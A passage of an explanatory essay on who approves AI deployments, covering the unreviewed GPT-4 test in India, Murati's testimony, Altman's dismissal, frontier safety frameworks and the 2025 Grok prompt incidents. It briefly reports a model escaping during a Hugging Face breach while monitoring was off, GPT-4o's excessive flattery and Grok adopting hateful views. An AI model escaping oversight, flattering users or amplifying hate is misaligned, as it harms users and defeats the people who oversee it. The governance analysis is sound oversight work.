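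The dispute is about a later test, in 2022. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the *New Yorker*'s finding that Microsoft quietly gave some Bing users in India access to GPT-4 before the DSB had cleared it. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, found out informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

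Madhyamam also says that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had advised against it, since someone there must have known enough to object. Hagey gives a clearer account, in which an OpenAI employee stopped a director in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned the test. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had raised it during the meeting. In her account, the independent directors were the ones who had not been informed. How much Altman knew, and when, remains uncertain.

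Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam places this confirmation after the *New Yorker* investigation. In March 2023, when OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft disclosed a different use of the model, confirming that the new Bing had been running on it for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). That disclosure covers the public preview of February 2023 but not a test in 2022.

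The complaints that Mollman describes don't prove that GPT-4 was behind Sydney's early behaviour, because Microsoft had used other models in India and users could not tell which one was answering. The evidence that GPT-4 was involved comes from the *New Yorker*'s reporting and Microsoft's later confirmation.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified about the test in Musk's lawsuit. She said the model itself did not pose a great risk, but the precedent mattered because companies need reliable safety processes before their models become more dangerous. If a company skips the review whenever a model seems harmless, the people who want to launch a model will end up deciding whether it needs one. Even if they were right about GPT-4, they may be wrong about a later model, and by then their colleagues will be used to skipping the review.

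The companies' own rule called for a review before a model's first release or its use in a product, and people in India who typed questions into Bing were using a product. They did not know that the model was unreleased. Still, an engineer who had just planned a limited trial could easily have thought of it as part of the safety work. A small test is often the safest way to find out how a product behaves, and Microsoft listed gradual release among the measures it had used to manage the risks of Bing's chatbot.

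The test is a good example of the unilateralist's curse, with companies in place of individuals. According to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI thought the test was a bad idea and Microsoft thought it was a good one, and the test went ahead because Microsoft could run it without OpenAI's consent. In the worked example above, one decision-maker takes the harmful act 16% of the time. If two can each act alone, at least one does so 29% of the time (1 − 0.8413^2). If both have to agree, they do so 2.5% of the time (0.1587^2). A joint board is supposed to reduce the probability to 2.5%, but it can do so only if neither company can put a model into use without the board's approval, and Microsoft evidently could.

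Microsoft ran the test without the DSB's approval, and OpenAI's directors were not told promptly. Microsoft could not have run it if the system that served GPT-4 to Bing had required a record of that approval. The directors would have heard about it sooner if OpenAI had required staff to report any missed review to them. Instead, they depended on an employee who happened to catch one of them as that director was leaving.

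### Mira Murati and the legal exemption

The best-supported episode is the one in which the review took place. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She said that what he told her was untrue. The court in Musk's lawsuit heard the deposition on May 6, 2026. Futurism's *Under Oath* notes that she was speaking under threat of perjury.

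Earlier reporting identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer documents. OpenAI announced it on November 6, 2023. According to Hagey, Murati asked the company's top lawyer about the exemption, and he told her he had said no such thing. Murati then made sure the model went to the DSB anyway.

Several summaries of her testimony leave out that last step and suggest, contrary to her account, that GPT-4 Turbo escaped review. She described a false statement that could have led to a missed review if she had accepted it.

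It was reasonable to ask whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. The DSB's process applied to models that reached certain levels of ability, and a cheaper version of a model the board had already reviewed might not be any more dangerous. Altman could have argued that the changes were too small to require a review and asked the DSB to decide. According to Murati, he instead told her that the lawyers had already settled the question.

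Her evidence is stronger than the evidence for the other episodes because she took part in the conversation and described it under oath, and Hagey reported that screenshots of her messages recorded the exchange at the time. She has some interest in the case, having founded an AI company that competes with OpenAI. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they had removed him, according to Khaleej Times.

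Even so, Murati could testify only to what Altman told her and what she learned from the lawyer. Altman might have misunderstood an earlier conversation with the legal department. Murati thought his conduct followed a pattern. She said he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", that he set executives against each other, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her.

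Altman testified the following week. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he attributed the lawsuit to Musk's wish to control OpenAI and profit from it. Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility.

In the GPT-4 Turbo episode, as in December 2022, false information about a review was exposed because someone checked with a source other than Altman. Toner had asked to see the documents in 2022, and Murati asked the lawyer whose authority Altman had invoked for GPT-4 Turbo. To avoid depending on individuals to make such checks, an organisation could require whoever grants an exemption to send it in writing directly to the reviewers.

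### How the episodes led to Altman's dismissal

In the autumn of 2023, some of these stories reached the independent directors together. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, compiled a memo about Altman and another about Brockman. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that independent directors had asked for the memo on Altman, that it ran to 52 pages, and that most of its screenshots came from Murati. He sent it in a self-deleting email to Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, because he was worried that it would leak. According to Hagey, the memo's examples included the exchange about GPT-4 Turbo.

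Tech Brew reports that Farrow and Marantz also obtained more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so his notes may help to show how Altman behaved in earlier years, but they can't be evidence about GPT-4's features or the test in India. Both Amodei and Sutskever went on to run competing companies.

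Before the memos, each director knew about a few incidents, and Altman had an explanation for each one. Someone who knows only about the ChatGPT launch may put it down to a busy week, but that is harder to do after also learning of a false assurance about features and a test that nobody mentioned. In experiments by Stasser and Titus, groups often missed the right answer because each member kept some of the facts to themselves. The memos countered that problem by putting many of the facts in one place.

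They had a serious weakness, though, because much of Sutskever's knowledge was second-hand. He acknowledged this in his deposition and said he had believed what Murati told him. He had not checked some of the stories with the people involved. When several incidents in a memo all come from one person, directors may mistake them for independent evidence and count that person's judgement several times. The GPT-4 Turbo exchange was easier to trust because Murati had checked it with the lawyer when it happened.

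The safety reviews were only part of the case against Altman. Toner also said that he had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. In October 2023, she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her removed from the board, which was already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. According to Hetzner, all four directors who voted for the dismissal concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them.

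### A surprise that lasted five days

On Friday, November 17, 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever dismissed Altman. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Most employees learned of the decision from the announcement. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, was told only minutes before the public.

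The directors had the right to dismiss the chief executive, so the decision broke no rule. But a critic could object to it as Toner objected to the launch of ChatGPT, because people with a great deal at stake learned of it from a public announcement. The directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because, according to Toner, Altman would have done everything he could to stop the board if he had suspected anything.

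This secrecy was damaging. Employees knew that a popular chief executive had gone, but the directors would not tell them about the features, the test in India or the false exemption. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, asked for a fuller justification but did not get one that satisfied her. When Altman messaged her to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026). She later told the court that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

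Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By November 22, Altman was back as chief executive with a new board, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had dismissed him to keep his seat.

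The directors had the authority to decide, but they could not keep the company running if nearly everyone left. The number of signatures is weaker evidence about Altman's honesty than it looks, because most of the employees had not seen the memos and many owned shares in a company whose value depended on his return. Some may also have felt pressure from colleagues to sign. But they were also reacting to what they could see, which was that the board had put their jobs at risk and wouldn't say why.

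Toner and McCauley concluded from the affair that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", in a 2024 article for *The Economist* quoted by Hetzner. The same events could also show a failure of preparation. The directors had the memos, including the screenshots about GPT-4 Turbo, but published none of this material, so their reversal doesn't show what would have happened if they had explained themselves on the first day.

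### What the outside review found

The new board appointed a committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. According to the summary, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct had not made the dismissal necessary.

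WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the directors. It found that the decision did not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or business partners. It also criticised the old board for acting quickly, without warning the main people affected, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns.

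OpenAI has relied on the finding about product safety in its replies to Toner, who lists false information about safety processes among her reasons for the dismissal. The finding and her account can both be true, because a director may believe that GPT-4 is safe enough to release and still dismiss a chief executive who gives wrong answers about whether anyone has reviewed it. Campbell made a similar distinction when she said that the test in India set a bad precedent but was not very dangerous. Toner also denied that any alarming technical advance had led to the dismissal.

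So the finding contradicts a claim Toner did not make, that the directors had removed Altman because a product was dangerous. It doesn't cover whether the DSB had approved the contested features or why nobody had told the directors about India. The full report may cover both, but OpenAI commissioned it and has decided how much to release.

### How *Musk v. Altman* ended

Some of these people testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. He had sued in 2024, claiming they had abandoned the organisation's nonprofit mission for profit. The trial began in a federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and jurors heard from Toner, McCauley, Sutskever, Murati, Zilis, Taylor and Altman, among others. According to Khaleej Times, Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, which would go to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI's safety reviews mattered to Musk's case only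 indirectly, as evidence of whether Altman could be trusted and whether the company had kept to its mission.

On May 18, 2026, the jury decided in favour of OpenAI and its executives because it found that Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing such claims. It therefore did not need to decide whether Altman had misled Murati about the lawyers or misled the directors about GPT-4.

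## 2023–2026: the approval rules the developers wrote

In December 2023, a month after the directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI published rules on who decides whether to proceed with a dangerous model. Anthropic had published a similar policy that September, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI followed. These documents, called *frontier safety frameworks*, set out which tests, safeguards and approvals a powerful model needs. Each company writes and interprets its own framework and can change it.

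Most pages of the developers' rules deal with how to measure danger. Usually only a few paragraphs cover who has the right to decide, but they determine whether an engineer needs anyone's approval to give a model a new capability.

### OpenAI's chief executive and his advisers

With the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of staff from across the company, to advise its leadership and board on safety decisions. The chief executive or someone he designated made those decisions, and the board could reverse them. OpenAI scored each model from low to critical in four areas of risk. It would release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, but could keep developing one that scored high. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, welcomed the separate thresholds for release and further training.

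OpenAI also promised to send the board the relevant documents without being asked. A year earlier, Toner had seen the Deployment Safety Board's paperwork only because she asked.

In May 2024, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Altman was a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions as chief executive. He left in September 2024, when OpenAI made the SSC an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee could delay a launch until its safety concerns were resolved. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee's role was to oversee major model releases. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said the SSC could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. But a model may get internet access inside the company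 months before anyone proposes to release it.

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the process in more detail. Before a deployment, staff run automated tests and send the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a Capabilities Report. SAG considers whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and a "Critical" model could create a new route. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

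If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how they plan to reduce the risk. SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

Leadership can also decide without SAG's participation. OpenAI says SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so a slow committee can't block a launch by doing nothing. A launch without SAG's advice may therefore comply with the rules, as long as the chief executive approved it. Leadership appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions SAG needs to make.

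Under the 2025 version, the SSC has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. The committee therefore has to do more of the work, including knowing what to ask for.

Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of SAG's recommendation, so an engineer who hears that SAG has approved something can check. OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. Any employee can report a skipped step, and OpenAI promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". It does not commit to suspending the model's new access pending the missed review.

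A dispute in February 2026 showed how much depends on OpenAI's interpretation of its own rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that a model with High cyber capability needed those safeguards only if it could also act autonomously over long periods. It called its own wording ambiguous, and settled the ambiguity itself in favour of the release it had already made. The framework supports both readings, since it lists the safeguards as a requirement for large-scale internal deployment but mentions long-range autonomy in the accompanying description of the risk.

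### Changes at OpenAI in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. This one covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to those it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. It refers readers to the 2025 framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach, for details of who decides on deployment, so that decision still belonged to the chief executive.

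After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced a broader rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. The rewrite would bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The 2025 version also required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI applied the 2025 thresholds to Astra and described the stronger safeguards in its announcement. Its 2025 statement about updating the framework was not a promise, but outsiders could not look up the standard for a Critical model before OpenAI had such a model.

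As of September 28, the company was still writing the new rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. According to the post, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" leaves it unclear which determinations SAG has to review.

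### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives roles to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2, from October 2024, staff fully assessed a model when it was notably more capable than the last one they had assessed. One trigger was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Another was six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques.

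Staff then wrote reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and sought comments from inside and outside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy the model. Before going ahead with a deployment, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. This reduced the risk that either body would learn of a deployment only after it had happened, but it gave neither an explicit veto.

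Anthropic's procedure for skipped steps is more specific than OpenAI's. Staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to the officer, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about the officer's own conduct can go to a board member. The officer must also promptly tell the board about any breach that poses a material risk of catastrophe.

When Anthropic published version 2 of its policy, it admitted some minor breaches. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had changed some test tasks without being sure that the policy allowed this. The company itself, rather than an outsider, judged that these lapses posed little risk. Still, few organisations disclose that they missed a deadline by three days, and the admission suggests that someone was checking compliance.

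Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the general form of the company's earlier commitment to pause if it lacked the safeguards a model needed. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It instead promised regular Risk Reports, outside review of those reports in some circumstances, and a public roadmap of safety goals. The policy kept the officer's post and the reporting procedure.

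This gave Anthropic's leaders more discretion. Under the older rule, an employee could point to a missing safeguard and say that work had to stop, whereas version 3.0 lets the company acknowledge that the safeguard is missing and explain why it is going ahead anyway. Going ahead may be right if a rival is about to release something worse, but employees will find it harder to show that anyone broke the policy.

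### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

These companies' frameworks are less clear about who decides. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version left approval to the "appropriate" governance body, while earlier versions had named possible bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council. The 2025 version also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research.

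Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gave the decision to senior decision-makers without naming their posts. Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk and would not release one that posed a high risk.

In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI planned to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers, but did not say who would approve a launch. It did set numerical criteria, such as requiring a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Somebody still has to choose the test and the pass mark, and decide what to do when a model only just fails.

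| Framework | What triggers review | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Internal use | If someone skips a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board; the SSC can halt releases | Major new agents, large-scale use of High cyber models, all Critical models | Staff can report it; OpenAI investigates |
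| Anthropic, version 2 as changed by 3.0 | A notably more capable model; since 3.0, also regular Risk Reports | Staff who write the reports, with other reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No explicit veto; the board has its general powers | Yes, where a model could add significant risk | Anonymous report to the officer, or to the board about the officer |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model nearing or reaching a critical capability level | Staff who write the safety case | "Appropriate" governance body | Not named | Large-scale use at certain AI research levels | No specific procedure |
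| Meta, February 2025 | A frontier model that could enable a listed catastrophe | Internal reviewers, with outside experts | Unnamed senior decision-makers | Not named | Limits on access to the riskiest models | No specific procedure |
| xAI, August 2025 | Tests for malicious use and loss of control | Risk owners | Not named | Not named | No separate approval rule | Staff can raise concerns |

An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic can find out whose approval counts. At a company whose rules refer only to senior decision-makers, an engineer with a deadline may ask the most senior person they know, who may say yes without having the authority to.

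### A request for internet access next week

Suppose a team has an unreleased model that it uses to write research software. The model works in a sandbox with saved copies of web pages, which are often out of date. The team wants to give it live internet access next week, for five people, with no plans for a public launch.

At OpenAI, the team would first have to work out whether the 2025 framework applies. It covers frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, but the assessment takes place before deployment, which could be months away. The framework also covers significant changes to how the company deploys an existing model, and agents used only inside the company if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". SAG decides unclear cases, but only if it hears about them, and the team may sincerely think its case is clear.

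If the model is no more capable than one SAG has already reviewed, and the existing reports still apply, the team probably doesn't need anyone's consent under the framework. If the model has High cyber capability, the rules require safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The team could argue that this requirement doesn't apply yet, because a deployment to five people isn't large-scale. If the model is Critical, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place even during development. SAG would assess them, and the chief executive or his designee would decide.

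The framework's security rules might stop the team sooner. For High models, changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review", so a second engineer might have to approve a change to the firewall. That engineer could reasonably check only whether the change was secure, not whether the model should be online. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that models run in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", which normally limit their outgoing connections. It does not name who can lift this restriction.

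After the breach, the answer depends more on the stage of development. In its November post, OpenAI ruled out live internet access during frontier training. But according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese report on the post, staff can give a model broader access to the internet, Slack and the company's code once it is in internal deployment. The team would need its model to pass the review between the two stages. If it has already passed, the published rules don't specify whether adding internet access requires another review.

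At Anthropic, the team would start with the latest Risk Report. If the new model is much more capable than those in the report, the question of internet access should go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If it isn't, internet access alone does not appear to require their consent. But if Anthropic had argued in the report that the model could do little harm because it was offline, connecting it would undermine that argument, and the team should tell the officer first. The team would notice the conflict only if someone on it had read the report closely.

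In May 2025, Anthropic also introduced stricter security rules for some models. They include requiring two people to approve access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and limiting how quickly data can leave the systems that hold them. Both measures mainly protect the weights from theft, so they might not apply to a team that lets the model browse the web without touching its weights. Anthropic would be more likely to notice the request for web access in the 24-hour review it introduced for Mythos Preview, if it held such a review for this model and the team had mentioned internet access by then.

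So in both companies the team could, in good faith, connect a fairly capable model to the live internet without asking anyone senior. The simplest remedy would be a rule requiring a named person outside the team to approve any unreleased model's first live connection.

### Three lines of defence

Developers also need someone to notice when a person ignores a good rule. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI adapted a model from banking and other industries for this purpose in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). The model divides responsibility for managing risk among the people who do the work, specialists who advise and challenge them, and auditors who check both.

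The first line consists of the researchers, engineers and managers who build and run the system. They are responsible for its risks as well as its results. In the internet example, the team's manager would ask for a record of the approval before anyone opened the connection. Software can make the same check. OpenAI announced a system called Control Room in November 2026, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case. This kind of check comes early enough to stop the team from adding the capability, but when a person does it by hand, that person may be the one who most wants the connection.

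Risk managers, compliance staff and security specialists form the second line. Each week they might compare a list of live network connections with a list of approvals and investigate any connection without an approval. They need to take the list of connections from the network itself, because a list reported by the team would omit any connection the team forgot or chose not to mention. SAG does some second-line work when it reviews reports and oversees compliance, but it is an advisory group of company leaders, so somebody else has to check the logs.

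Internal auditors are the third line. They work for the company but report to the board and are independent of the managers they examine. An auditor might pick 30 new permissions from the past quarter and check who approved each one, on what evidence, and whether the approval came before the permission took effect. By then, our team's model would have been online for weeks. But the auditor might find that the weekly comparison had missed half of the company's networks, which would matter more than one unapproved connection.

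Auditors can also catch false assurances, because they check the original source, as Toner and Murati did. Both did so because they were suspicious, whereas auditors check a sample even when nobody suspects anything.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argues that auditors would give the board a more accurate picture of risk and give whistleblowers a point of contact. He acknowledges that good auditors with a technical understanding of AI are scarce, and that an audit can create false confidence if it checks that procedures exist without checking that they work. There is also little direct evidence that the three lines reduce harm. Many banks had similar structures before the 2008 financial crisis and still took disastrous risks.

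Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier consider a further safeguard in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023). They discuss what the board's responsibilities, membership, decision process and resources should be, and whether it should sit inside or outside the company. An inside board can get information more easily, while an outside one is more independent but may never hear about a five-person trial. A board can also fail over its membership. In 2019, Google cancelled an outside advisory council about a week after announcing it, following protests over one of its members.

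For skipped reviews, the most important choices are whether the board's decisions are binding and whether it can get information without going through management. A board can't veto a launch it doesn't know about, even if its vetoes are binding. A board that can see the approval records but has no veto can at least raise the alarm.

### The chief executive has the last word

Critics object that these frameworks, despite their reports and committees, leave the final decision to the chief executive, who has the most reason to approve. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, analysed what OpenAI's rules demand, encourage and allow, and concluded that they let the chief executive deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, praises OpenAI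 for addressing misalignment during internal deployment, but complains that the company generally doesn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

A defender could reply that somebody has to decide, and that a named chief executive is easier to hold responsible than a committee. SAG's advice isn't binding, but it still has value because OpenAI has committed to documenting SAG's reasoning. If a chief executive overrides the advice, directors, and perhaps courts, can read that record later. The board can also reverse the decision.

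The reply is right about responsibility, but the quality of the decision still depends largely on one person. A harmful approval is much less likely when two people with independent judgement must both agree, as in the worked example above. OpenAI's framework requires only the chief executive's consent, and the board can step in afterwards if it finds out in time.

Anthropic gets closer to requiring two people's consent by involving the Responsible Scaling Officer. But the officers so far have been co-founders who work alongside the chief executive, so their errors are unlikely to be independent of the chief executive's. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has a similar problem, because the leaders it advises appoint its members.

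The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could provide a stronger check on the chief executive. In November 2023, the directors' main way to restrain Altman was to dismiss him, and doing so nearly destroyed the company. Delaying a launch by a month is a much smaller step, which a committee might be willing to take. For this to work, the Safety Advisory Group would have to send its recommendations directly to the SSC, especially those the chief executive rejects.

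### Grants too small to review

Another objection is that some decisions never reach the chief executive. The frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risks, so small capability grants can pass without review. Editing Grok's prompt posed no plausible risk of killing thousands of people. Giving a coding assistant one more password doesn't pose that risk either, but a company may do it hundreds of times.

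Developers can answer that this is deliberate. A committee that reviewed every password would have little time for a model that could help make a biological weapon, and staff would soon learn to avoid the committee. Ordinary security rules are supposed to cover small changes. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes the usual company precautions for its own staff, such as giving each person only the access their job requires and keeping records of changes. It also calls for a new assessment when "significant new features" make an earlier report out of date.

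This is a good argument for having thresholds, but it assumes that the company can tell which side of a threshold a model is on. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. That choice was reasonable given how capable OpenAI thought the model was.

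Small grants of capability can also add up, as in Kwon and Casper's example of the system that changed substantially between January and March. A model could reach a point that SAG would have wanted to assess even though no single change counted as significant.

A company could deal with both problems by tying some approvals to the type of access, whatever the model's score. OpenAI's ban on live internet access during frontier training works this way. An engineer can tell that the connection is forbidden without estimating how good the model is at hacking, and a monitoring tool can detect a breach whatever anyone's intentions. Similar rules could cover production passwords, permission to publish, and the power to change a model's own monitoring. They would cause some delay, mostly to harmless requests, and they would not have stopped the edit to Grok's prompt, which gave the chatbot no new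 access.

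## 2025: changes to live chatbots that were not reviewed, or were approved over doubts

Frontier safety frameworks leave most changes to a live chatbot to a company's ordinary engineering rules. In February, May and July 2025, changes to xAI's Grok either bypassed those rules or were not caught by them, and xAI later disowned all three. In April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, even though some of the reviewers it had consulted had doubts. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people too much.

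Almost everything known about each company's internal decisions comes from the company itself. Outsiders could see the chatbots' answers and some of Grok's prompts, but not who had approved the changes.

### February: an instruction to ignore sources

About a week after Grok 3's release, users of X, Musk's social network, found a new line in the model's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Babuschkin said an employee made the edit "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". According to Nolan, Babuschkin also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved.

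Culture is a weak explanation, because companies often hire from competitors and a newcomer's mistake reaches the public only if nothing stops it first. Babuschkin thought critics were making too much of one employee's edit. In a since-deleted post, he said that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, 2025). That openness helped in February, but users could object only after the new instruction had started affecting Grok's answers.

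### May: an edit at 3:15 in the morning

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began to talk about "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of HBO's streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" She got the same answer about South Africa. Because the replies made nearly identical points, she concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and made it appear far more often than intended, Newsday (2025) reported.

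xAI explained itself nearly two days later. It said the edit had directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic", against company policy, and that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. The company never named the person responsible. VentureBeat noted that it also gave no technical details of what had changed or how the edit got through, and Engadget that it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

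That silence makes it hard to learn from the episode, because the fix depends on how the person bypassed review. They might have used an administrator's exemption, borrowed a colleague's credentials, or edited the live prompt by a route that review didn't cover.

The May statement also left people guessing about Musk, who has often made similar claims about South Africa, because it didn't say who was or wasn't involved. In February, Babuschkin had ruled him out. Grok told a journalist that Musk wouldn't need to change the prompt secretly, but this is worthless as evidence because a chatbot has no information about who edited its instructions. Grok also claimed that its prompt had required it to accept "white genocide" as real, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that language models often invent such things.

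xAI promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

### July: old instructions in a new update

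On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". PolitiFact reports that over the weekend, the company added two instructions to Grok's published prompt: to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

By Tuesday, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". It singled out a user with the surname Steinberg, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and said Adolf Hitler was best suited to deal with what it called anti-white hate. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, and Grok stopped giving text answers that afternoon, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

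Most observers blamed the weekend's instructions, but in a statement late on July 11, xAI blamed an update to an "upstream code path", meaning code that other parts of a system depend on. It said the update, at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, had brought back deprecated instructions, which are old ones that developers have marked as obsolete but not deleted. The update was live for 16 hours.

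xAI said it found the harmful lines through *ablations*, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others called for it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines made Grok follow the views already in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation at length.

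xAI's account fits the timing of the worst answers, and on July 15 the company brought back a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" claims, which suggests that it believed its own diagnosis. But nobody outside xAI has been able to repeat the ablations on the live system. A developer quoted by Willison, Ian Bicking, doubted that any prompt could fully explain the behaviour, because a small change in wording doesn't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If he is right, the old instructions exposed a weakness that was already in the model, and reviewing prompts more carefully would leave that weakness in place.

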